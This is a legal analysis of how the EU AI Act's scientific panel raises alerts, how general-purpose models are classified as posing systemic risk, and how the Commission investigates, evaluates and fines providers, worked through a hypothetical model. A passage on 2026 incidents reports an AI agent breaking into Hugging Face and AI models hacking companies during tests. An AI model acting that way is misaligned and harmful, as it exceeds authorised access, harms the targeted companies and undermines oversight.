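The adviser may have more day-to-day influence than any member of the panel. Petropoulos and Reddel expected the adviser to strongly affect hiring and operations, and urged the Commission not to appoint an existing official (*The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the post was still vacant in December 2025.

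The post has since gone to Abate, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. He was one of the panel's original members, and the Commission's list still included him on 5 November 2026, though it may have been out of date. If he does hold both positions, he could vote to send an alert and then help the AI Office assess it. Article 10 doesn't clearly prevent this, because it bans ties to AI providers, not to the Commission. Article 68's ban on taking instructions is a more serious obstacle, since someone who works for the AI Office would normally have to follow its instructions. The Commission could avoid the conflict by giving his panel seat to someone from the reserve list.

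## Raising a qualified alert

Members of the scientific panel can advise the AI Office informally, but only a qualified alert obliges the Office to decide whether to act on a model. The rules are in Article 90 of the AI Act and Articles 18 and 19 of the 2025 implementing regulation. The final text of the Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026) left Article 90 unchanged.

### The two grounds

The European Commission's *Article 90*, part of its online guide to the Act, reproduces the provision. The panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model:

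- poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or
- meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk.

Under the first ground, the panel doesn't have to show that the provider broke any rule. A provider might carry out every required test and still release a dangerous model. But the risk has to be specific. Evidence that a particular model lets unskilled people run a particular fraud across several countries might be enough, but a general worry that AI makes fraud easier would not. Article 90 doesn't define "at Union level", so it is unclear whether harm in one member state counts when the model is available in the other 26.

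It is also unclear whether the first ground covers less capable models. The ground itself refers only to a risk, but the title of Article 90 mentions "systemic risks", and an alert must give a contact point for the provider of the "model with systemic risk concerned". The contact rule can't limit alerts to models the Commission has already classified, because the second ground exists largely for models it hasn't classified.

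The second ground is useful if a developer has not told the Commission about a very large model, or if a model trained below the 10²⁵ threshold performs as well as those above it. The panel might point to the number of registered users or the size of the training dataset, two of the criteria that artificialintelligenceact.eu lists. Such an alert can lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk.

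An alert must give the provider's contact point and describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for raising it. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself.

### What "reason to suspect" demands

The Act does not define this phrase, but it can be compared with the provisions on AI systems that the Omnibus added. A national authority that wants the AI Office to assess a system needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" a breach. The Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" one before it opens a formal investigation of a system. The panel needs only a "reason". Parliament and the Council agreed on the panel's wording two years before the Omnibus and for a different purpose, so they may not have intended the contrast. Still, the plain meaning is that the panel can raise an alert on less evidence.

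An alert must be "duly reasoned", so the panel can't rely on intuition. A reasonable test is whether the panel can name the model, describe the harm and point to facts that make the harm plausible. Those facts could come from a published test, a security incident or a credible estimate of the computing power used in training. The panel doesn't have to prove that harm is likely. Article 90 lets the Commission use its powers after an alert "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which would make little sense if the panel had to settle it first.

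### An invented alert

Suppose a company releases a model called Tamarind in spring 2027. A panel member who studies cyberattacks tests the public version and finds that it can break into software used by hospitals in nine member states. The provider's safeguards are easy to get around.

She and two colleagues can start drafting the same day, because the European Commission's implementing regulation lets members prepare alerts on their own initiative. If they want evidence from hospitals, the software maker or other outsiders, three members can ask for a hearing, which the Chair may then ask the secretariat to organise. But the secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, which could reveal the weakness to attackers before anyone has fixed it. A hearing would work better for a slower problem, such as manipulation of voters.

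The draft then needs votes from 31 of the 60 members, so an alert with 30 votes for and 10 against fails. The preamble to the regulation justifies this threshold by the possible consequences for the provider.

The panel's rules of procedure could make the threshold much easier to reach. They must cover voting, "including through silence procedure", under which members who don't object by a deadline usually count as agreeing. If the panel used that method for alerts, an expert who didn't respond would help the alert pass instead of making the threshold harder to reach. A provider could argue that silence doesn't amount to a decision by 31 members. If an alert might end up in court, the panel would be wise to collect 31 explicit votes.

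After the vote, the panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure interface that the AI Office provides. The interface must also let the panel correct, modify or withdraw an alert.

The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It can ask for more information at any point before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the information arrives. For Tamarind, the dates might be:

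- **3 May:** The panel sends the alert, and the AI Office has until 17 May to decide.
- **14 May:** The Office asks for full records of the hospital-software tests.
- **28 May:** The experts supply the records, and a new two-week period begins.
- **11 June:** The new deadline arrives.

The wait has grown from two weeks to more than five. The Office could also ask another question on 10 June, because the regulation doesn't limit the number of requests. The experts can shorten the delay by attaching their test records at the start and answering questions quickly, but they can't prevent further questions.

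The regulation doesn't make clear who should answer the Office's questions about an alert. It lets the Office question "the requesting member", although an alert comes from the panel as a whole. The same wording appears in the rules on information requests, which a single member submits, so the drafters probably copied it. The member who wrote the alert could presumably send test records without another vote. If an answer changed the alert's conclusion, the other members who voted for it might reasonably want a say. The rules of procedure could settle this.

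By 11 June the AI Office must either launch a measure under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. It could send the provider a request for information, evaluate Tamarind or request corrective measures. The regulation gives the Office no option to keep an alert open while it watches developments, and sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

The Office must inform the AI Board before it launches a measure. The secretariat then consults the Chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measure. The expert who found the problem might be one of the three, but has no right to be appointed.

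Under Article 91, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request for information. The better reading is that opening this dialogue doesn't count as launching a measure, because Article 91 presents it as an optional step before the measure. The Office might argue that it does count, which would let it avoid both a formal request and a decision to close the alert.

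### Evidence from inside the company

Outside tests can show only what the public version of Tamarind does, not whether the developer knew about the danger, how it tested earlier versions or how much computing power it used. Under Article 91, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission "may" question a provider after a "duly substantiated request" from the panel. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by Springlex, says this procedure should give the panel the information it needs for its alerts.

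The implementing regulation makes this procedure demanding. A rapporteur must submit the request with the support of at least one third of the panel's members (20 of 60). In it, the rapporteur must show that they can't do the task without the information and that they are asking for no more than the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to assess whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. As with an alert, the period restarts if the Office asks for more details.

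The first of these conditions could be hard to meet for an alert. If the experts already have reason to suspect a risk, the AI Office can reply that they have enough to send the alert without the provider's documents. Without such a reason, they will struggle to explain why they need documents about this particular model. The strongest request would be based on signs of danger that the experts can't interpret without a specific record, such as an internal test result.

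If the Office agrees that the information is necessary, it "may" prepare a request for the Commission to issue, but it does not have to. It can also deny the experts access to the provider's reply if it foresees risks to security or confidentiality.

Only the rapporteur and contributors can see the provider's documents, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must promise to use them only for the stated purpose and describe how the team will keep them safe. This protects trade secrets, but even if all three experts with access support an alert, they still need 28 votes from colleagues who haven't seen the main evidence. The regulation doesn't specify how the three could present that evidence, and members who break confidentiality risk dismissal. They would probably have to describe their conclusions in general terms and ask the others to trust them.

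#### Own-initiative alerts without a rapporteur

The experts drafting the Tamarind alert may not be able to use this procedure, because the regulation allows a request only from a member who "has been appointed by the Secretariat as rapporteur", and nobody appointed them. The Commission can appoint a rapporteur for any of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3), including alerts, but it doesn't have to.

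Read literally, the regulation lets the experts start work on an alert on their own initiative, but they can't use the information procedure to seek a provider's documents unless Commission staff first agree to appoint a rapporteur.

There is a good argument against such a strict reading. Article 91 refers to a request "from the scientific panel" and doesn't mention a rapporteur. An implementing regulation should help apply the Act, not remove a power the Act provides, and the preamble clearly connects that power with alerts. If 20 members supported a request and the Commission refused to appoint a rapporteur, the panel could argue that the refusal defeated the purpose of Article 91. The Commission could avoid the dispute by agreeing to appoint one whenever 20 members ask.

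Article 91 also cites the wrong paragraph. It limits information requests to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph sets the conditions for membership, such as independence from AI providers. The tasks are in Article 68(3), which the implementing regulation cites correctly. Parliament and the Council didn't correct the error in the Omnibus. A provider could try to exploit it, though a court would probably reject a reading that prevented the panel from ever using the power.

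### Closing an alert without an explanation

The panel has better safeguards when it asks for documents than when it warns of a danger:

| | Request for information | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed | 20 of 60 members | 31 of 60 members |
| Who submits it | An appointed rapporteur | The panel |
| Time limit for the AI Office | Two weeks once complete | Two weeks once complete |
| If the Office finds no grounds to act | It must give the panel reasons | It closes the alert; the regulation mentions no reasons |
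| Information for the Board | Regular reports on all requests and decisions | Notice before a measure |

The lower threshold for a request makes sense, because experts need evidence before they can reach a conclusion. The difference in when the AI Office must give reasons is harder to justify. It must explain why it won't ask a company for information, but the regulation doesn't require it to explain why it won't act on a warning from at least 31 experts. The Office must also give national authorities its reasons when it refuses them the panel's help or declines their request to act on a system under its exclusive supervision.

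The Commission may have wanted to protect its freedom to choose cases. A written explanation could reveal confidential information or help a provider argue later that the Office had cleared its model. But the same risks arise with requests for which the Office must give reasons, and the Office could explain its decision to the panel in confidence. EU law generally requires reasons for legal acts, although it is doubtful that closing an alert counts as one. Whether anyone could challenge the closure in court is a separate question.

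The regulation doesn't prevent the experts from raising a second alert about Tamarind, but without reasons from the Office, they would have to guess whether it doubted their tests, thought the risk too small or already had a solution.

The Office doesn't have to inform the Board if it takes no action on an alert, so the Board might not know that the panel had sent one and could hardly give an opinion on it. A regular report on closed alerts, like the one on information requests, would fix this with little extra work.

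### The panel's record in 2026

When the panel gained the power to send alerts on 2 August 2026, the Commission already knew about the year's most prominent incidents. An agent running on OpenAI models had broken into the AI development platform Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both developers had briefed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

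The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them without mentioning an alert. The Commission can question a provider without an alert, so an alert about something it is already investigating would add little legally.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Panel members contributed questions to the later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission describes those requests as the AI Office's own. The members therefore apparently didn't use the panel's separate information procedure, in which case the rules of that procedure don't entitle them to see the companies' answers.

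At the regular meeting on 23 November, the Office told members about its first enforcement actions. Almost six months after the panel's appointment, much of its work was still undecided, and they went on to discuss the scope of its initial work in five areas: model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and other social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

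No qualified alert appears in the Commission's public accounts of the panel up to 25 November 2026. The panel most likely hasn't sent one, but the public record can't confirm this. The secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations" unless they contain confidential information. The regulation doesn't specify whether an alert counts as an opinion, so the AI Office could receive and close one without anything being published.

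The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's rules of procedure on a dedicated website without undue delay, but the European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, didn't include them. The panel may not have adopted them yet, or they may be elsewhere. The panel can send an alert without them, because the regulation already sets the majority needed and what an alert must contain. But outsiders can't tell whether silence counts as consent, or how quickly the panel could organise a vote in an emergency.

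### Informal advice or a formal alert

Informal advice was probably the right choice for the October questions. The AI Office was already pursuing the incidents, and the experts could improve its questions without first persuading 30 colleagues. Informal advice can also begin before anyone has enough evidence for an alert. If Abate, the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, is still a member of the panel, the panel has an unusually direct channel to the Office.

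Informal advice is weak because the Office can ignore it without making a decision or telling the Board. Outsiders also can't tell whether anyone is acting. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) quotes a group of small technology companies that called Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "silent". The Commission was in contact with OpenAI at the time, but only in private.

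An alert is therefore most useful when the experts and the AI Office disagree, or when the Office has overlooked a model. An alert records the view of a majority of the panel and forces a decision, though the Office can delay it. The experts can also combine the two methods, for example by sharing their concerns about Tamarind informally, giving the Office a short time to respond and preparing an alert meanwhile. Friendly discussions could continue for months because nobody wants to damage the relationship, but members could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a date for the vote.

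### False alarms and missed warnings

A mistaken alert could hurt a provider's reputation, especially if it leaked, and take up staff time at the company and the AI Office. Several mistaken alerts in a row would make officials less likely to take the next one seriously. But an alert can't by itself remove a model from the market or lead to a fine. The Commission may respond with a few questions, and the panel can withdraw an alert if new evidence shows it was wrong.

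A missed warning can do far more harm than a false alarm if a model helps someone attack hospitals or make a weapon. Suppose an alert would prevent 20 times as much harm as a false alarm would cause. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the alert is worthwhile when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/21 (about 5%). The figure of 20 is only an illustration, and it has to allow for the chance that the AI Office closes the alert or that the provider would have fixed the problem anyway. For a minor risk the ratio could be much lower, and the panel should then require stronger evidence.

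The calculation matters for how members vote. The test under Article 90 is whether there is reason to suspect a risk, and a 20% chance that Tamarind enables a serious attack on hospitals could easily be enough, even though the danger is probably not real. If members waited until they thought the danger more likely than not, the panel would stay silent in many cases where the Commission ought to investigate.

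## Deciding that a model poses systemic risk

The scientific panel can use an alert to propose that a model has systemic risk, but a model can also acquire that status through the amount of computing power that went into its training. Article 51 of the AI Act provides two routes:

- The model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.
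- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The Act calls this designation.

Article 52 sets out the procedure for both. The Omnibus did not change it, as the text in the European Commission's *Article 52* shows.

### Estimating the computation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count. They don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. For many large language models, a provider can use this estimate:

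training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change, which gives the 6 in the formula. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

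Take two invented models, each with 15 trillion tokens of training data:

- **400 billion parameters:** 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The law presumes that this model has high-impact capabilities.
- **70 billion parameters:** 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is 63% of the threshold, so in practice the Commission would have to designate the model.

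Meta's Llama 3 405B is close to the first example. The trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's regulator RTR put the model at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Providers' estimates may be off by up to 30%. An error of that size would not change the result in either example, but a model estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ could be above the threshold.

A provider can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. At half their peak speed, 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 53 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model and would pass 10²⁵ operations around day 15.

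The total includes later fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic data, even samples that the provider throws away. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model for distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's outputs. If the 70-billion-parameter model were distilled from the 400-billion-parameter one, its provider would not have to add the parent's 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the smaller model could gain much of the parent's ability and stay below the threshold.

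The European Commission narrows this gap by treating everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. That might cover a provider's own distilled version, but probably not one that a competitor trained on the original model's outputs.

### The provider's notification and defence

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips and plan their data well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run. If a company settles its plan for the 400-billion-parameter model on 1 March, it must notify by 15 March, even if training starts in April. The company reports the estimate to two significant figures and explains its method.

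A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep checking whether the model crosses it. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross it if the company extended training to about 24 trillion tokens.

With the notification, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The provider has to prove this, and if it notifies before training, it can offer only forecasts of the model's abilities. The guidelines accept forecast benchmark results and advise providers to add details such as the model's architecture, training methods and expected use of tools.

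The best argument for the 400-billion-parameter model would be that it is well behind the most advanced models. The Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so this argument gets stronger as competitors improve. But the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this one is at 3.6 times the threshold, which weakens the argument considerably.

Safeguards don't exempt a model from being classified as posing systemic risk. Even if a provider has excellent filters against requests for help with weapons, the underlying model still has the dangerous ability, and someone must keep checking that the filters work. The provider can use the filters to meet its duties after classification.

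If the Commission plans to reject a provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision, give it access to the file and hear its response. The final decision must include reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it tells the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the 400-billion model, they would apply from around day 15 of training. A provider could object that Article 2 exempts development work before a model reaches the market. The Commission could reply that the Act plainly expects notification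 before then, but a duty to notify doesn't determine when the other duties begin.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The provider of the 70-billion model may have nothing to notify, even if the model is exceptionally capable. The European Commission interprets Article 52 as requiring notification, for now, only when a model passes the computation threshold or when a provider makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Read literally, the article requires notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, however little computation it took. The Commission's narrower reading spares smaller companies from having to rank themselves against the leading developers, but it leaves the Commission to find highly capable models below the threshold.

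Annex XIII lists what it must consider when it designates a model:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU
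- the number of registered end users

The list does not weight its criteria or set a minimum score. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents. Officials might therefore designate the 70-billion model because it can carry out a long cyberattack without help, even if it has few users.

It is less clear whether the Commission could designate a model with unremarkable capabilities only because millions of people use it. Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact", so wide use could be enough. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and the provider could argue that its model has none. A court might still accept wide use alone, because otherwise the words "or an impact" would add little. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show both wide use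 and strong capabilities.

#### Who makes the judgement

The Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, and the AI Office prepares the case. The Office can also consult a separate pool of experts that the Commission set up at the Joint Research Centre to advise on classifying models. The scientific panel can send an alert and the Board can give an opinion, but neither has a veto. The Commission may leave a model unclassified after an alert, or designate one that the panel thinks is harmless.

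Article 52 contains another doubtful cross-reference. It lets the Commission designate a model after an alert under Article 90(1)(a), which covers models that pose a concrete risk, but doesn't mention point (b), which covers models that meet the conditions in Article 51. This is probably a slip, because the Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models it might need to classify as posing systemic risk. The omission makes little practical difference, since the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

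The Commission can also designate models whose providers should have notified it and didn't. Those providers' duties apply from the date the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine them for failing to notify. For the 70-billion model, the duties would start only when the Commission informed the provider. The guidelines describe the right to a hearing only for cases where the Commission rejects a provider's arguments. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a hearing before any individual decision that harms a person or company, so the Commission should offer one before a designation too.

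### Asking for another look

Six months after designation, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designated the 70-billion model on 1 June 2027, the provider could apply from 1 December and argue, for example, that newer models were far more capable. The Commission may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

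This procedure covers only models that the Commission designated on the Annex XIII criteria. The provider of the 400-billion model had to present its arguments with the notification, and Article 52 gives it no later opportunity, even if the model is obsolete three years later. The provider could still write to the Commission, but it would have no procedure to rely on. This restriction is hard to defend, because the test compares a model with the most advanced ones, and every model eventually falls behind them.

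### The missing public record

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains how to submit notifications and reassessment requests but does not include the list. The Commission may have published it elsewhere, but a provider or researcher would reasonably look on this page first.

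A list of models that pose systemic risk would help companies that build on them check which duties their suppliers have. It would also help outside researchers spot a missing model and tell the AI Office or a panel member.

The European Commission's account of its work with the panel up to 25 November 2026 includes no designations, and no provider is publicly known to have contested one. The hardest parts of the procedure, including the meaning of "equivalent" impact, therefore appear untested.

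### Pressure to raise the threshold

The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late 2026, although critics had called it outdated for at least a year. The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Apple and Google, complained in November 2025 that the proposed Omnibus did not raise it, Euronews reported. CCIA has an interest in fewer duties for its members, but experts and EU governments had also urged an update. Bertuzzi (2026) reported this in April in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, along with the estimate that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to an update.

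Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, expected hundreds of models to pass the threshold in the next few years, according to 聯合新聞網's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*. He questioned how the AI Office would supervise them all. Many providers could argue that their models were far less advanced than the leading ones, and a defence meant for exceptional cases would become routine. The Office would then spend its time on the models that probably matter least. It chose about ten companies with the most advanced models for its first safety questions under the Act, according to Virkkunen in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

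The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission decides when an adjustment is necessary, and Parliament or the Council can block it. Based on an internal note, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. It and Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) both report that the note gave low priority to rules on the criteria for designation. It was unclear whether the Commission would still adopt the rules in 2026.

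Those priorities work poorly together. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the 400-billion-parameter model would fall below it, and designation would be the main way to keep the model subject to the extra duties. A higher threshold would therefore make the system depend more on criteria that the Commission has put off developing. The Commission can already use the criteria in Annex XIII, but officials would have to decide in each case how much weight to give each one.

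### A fixed number or expert assessment

A computation threshold is the only practical basis for early notification, because a company knows before training roughly how much computation it will use but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The European Commission says that computation combines model size and data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily, though it admits that the figure is an imperfect proxy for capability. I think the threshold also has a legal advantage, because it puts the burden on the provider, so the AI Office doesn't have to prove a model's capabilities before the duties apply.

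But a fixed compute threshold misses efficient models, distilled models and models that get better results by using more computation each time they run. Expert assessment can catch these, and it can also consider the tools a model has and how many people rely on it.

The drawback of designation is that experts need time and access to the model. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the most advanced models were becoming harder to evaluate and that the work required a great deal of expertise. Designation also gives the provider more to dispute, including the choice of tests and the weight of each criterion.

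Article 51 allows the Commission to add benchmarks, so a high score on a test of cyberattack skills might count towards classification even if a model was trained with little computation. But providers would know their models' scores only after training, and the Commission would have to replace tests as models reached top scores.

It would be better to set one threshold for notification and a higher one for the duties. The AI Office would still hear about the 400-billion model early, and experts could decide whether it needed the full set of duties. With a single threshold, as now, raising it would remove both the duties and the early warning. Setting two thresholds would probably require Parliament and the Council to amend Article 52, because it ties notification to the same condition as classification.

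## Investigating a provider and imposing measures

Under Articles 89 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can question the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model, request changes or a withdrawal, and impose a fine. The European Commission's *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* give the current wording of the most important rules. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the procedure for evaluations and fines. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

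| Step | What the Commission needs | Role of the AI Board | Provider's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | No suspicion; a complaint may prompt it | None | None specific to this step |
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 to 93) | A formal request in prospect | None | No fine for declining |
| Information request (Article 91) | A need for the information to assess compliance | Notice, at least after an alert | A written purpose, legal basis and deadline |
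| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Consultation beforehand | Written reasons; a chance to object to the experts |
| Measures (Article 93) | Necessity; for risk mitigation, also an evaluation | Notice, at least after an alert | Normally a hearing first |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | Notice "as appropriate" | Preliminary findings, a reply, access to the file and a court |

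The Commission doesn't have to take the steps in this order. It can fine a provider without evaluating its model, and Article 93 doesn't require it to ask for documents before it requests a withdrawal.

### Complaints and dialogue

*Article 89 Monitoring actions* allows the AI Office to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and keep to any code of practice they have signed. Companies that build on another firm's model have a right to complain to the Office. A complaint must include the model provider's contact point, the facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons for suspecting a breach.

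The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that complainants must identify themselves. That could deter a start-up whose product depends on the supplier it wants to report, although the Commission promises confidentiality. People who work with a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool anonymously. A company hacked by an AI agent has a right to complain under Article 89 only if it also builds on the agent's underlying model, though it can still write to the AI Office.

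The Act sets no deadline for answering a complaint. The Commission has to hear the complainant only if the complaint leads to fine proceedings, and it must do so before closing them.

Most supervision so far has been informal. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers where these dialogues aren't enough. The Act separately provides for a structured dialogue, which the AI Office may open before it requests information, access to a model or a corrective measure. Providers can decline, but a dialogue about measures is their only chance to offer commitments that end the case, so they have a reason to take part.

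### Information requests

Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Act leaves the deadline for the reply to the Commission, which sets it in each request and can extend it if the provider gives good reasons before it expires.

It is less clear whether a provider may refuse to answer. For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the Act distinguishes simple requests from requests by formal decision. Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a simple request, but risks a fine if its answer is incorrect or misleading. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. Yet the first requests to model providers were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a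 lawyer who represents such providers.

A provider would take a considerable risk by ignoring one of these letters because of its title. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. The provider could argue that the Commission misled it by using a label from the procedure in which answers are voluntary. The Commission could prevent this dispute by stating in each letter whether an answer is compulsory.

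### Evaluating a model

Suppose the AI Office wants to follow up the alert about Tamarind, the hypothetical model that can break into hospital software. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model on two grounds. It can assess whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level without requesting information first. The second ground covers only models with systemic risk, so if Tamarind doesn't yet have that status, the Commission would have to classify it or start with an information request.

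The Commission then adopts a decision that specifies what access it wants and by when. Under the procedural regulation, this can include:

- source code and model weights (the trained parameters)
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have

The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging so that it can't see which tests the evaluators run. This makes it harder for the provider to prepare for the tests. But it also deprives the provider of a record of what outsiders did with its model, so the Commission may order this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

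The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, select other experts through an open call or a standing list, or buy the service through public procurement. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Those contracts do not automatically disqualify the expert, which gives the Commission some discretion. A stricter rule would exclude many qualified people, because specialist testing firms often work for AI developers.

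A provider can object to an expert only after the appointment. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the person doesn't meet the criteria, a standard few objections will satisfy. The regulation also cites the wrong paragraph for these objections, an error similar to those in Articles 75 and 91.

### Measures, commitments and urgent orders

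After its investigation, the Commission can request three kinds of measure under Article 93:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties of all model providers and the duty of foreign providers to appoint an EU representative
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
- a restriction on the model's availability, its withdrawal or its recall

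The first kind does not cover Article 55, which sets out the extra duties for systemic-risk models. If Tamarind's provider failed to report a serious incident, the Commission could not use an Article 93 compliance request to make it report. It could instead ask for the information under Article 91 or impose a fine. Parliament and the Council may have thought that risk-reduction measures would cover Article 55, but those measures require an evaluation, which is a lot of work just to obtain a missing report.

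Measures under Article 93 take the form of requests, although a provider that refuses one risks a fine. Before the Commission makes a request, Article 94 gives the provider the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must state its exact grounds and, except in urgent cases, allow at least ten working days for a response.

The provider of a systemic-risk model can instead offer commitments during the structured dialogue. Tamarind's provider might promise to block the hospital attacks and let outsiders test the fix. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

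If the provider breaks its commitment, the Commission can reopen any fine proceedings it had closed. It probably could not fine the provider for the broken commitment alone, because Article 101 covers failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", and the provider offered the commitment without a request. The Commission could still fine the provider for the original breach, if there was one. It therefore has reason to record the evidence of a breach before accepting a commitment.

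The procedural regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including a temporary ban on making a model available, before it opens fine proceedings. The Commission must have prima facie evidence of a breach and an urgent reason, such as a risk of serious damage to health or safety.

The power to impose interim measures has a weak legal basis, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention them. Those articles provide for detailed Commission rules on evaluations and on proceedings that may lead to a fine, and an emergency ban is more than a detail of either. Estonia raised a similar objection about AI systems during the Omnibus negotiations. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to request a withdrawal, so the regulation only sets out how to do so in an emergency. That reply would be more convincing if the regulation provided for a request rather than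 an order. A provider whose flagship model was taken off the market would have strong reason to challenge the legal basis in court.

### Calculating and contesting a fine

The maximum fine for a model provider is the higher of two amounts:

ceiling = max(3% × annual worldwide turnover, €15 million)

The two are equal when turnover is €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million. Above that point, the percentage determines the ceiling.

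| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |

The ceiling is therefore proportionally higher for small companies. A start-up with an annual turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined more than that amount, though Article 101 also requires fines to be proportionate.

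Press reports sometimes give a higher maximum. TVN24's article on OpenAI and Anthropic, *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, mentions €35 million or 7% of turnover. Those figures apply to banned AI practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation, not to breaches of the duties for models. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €1.4 billion for a banned practice and €600 million for a breach of the model duties.

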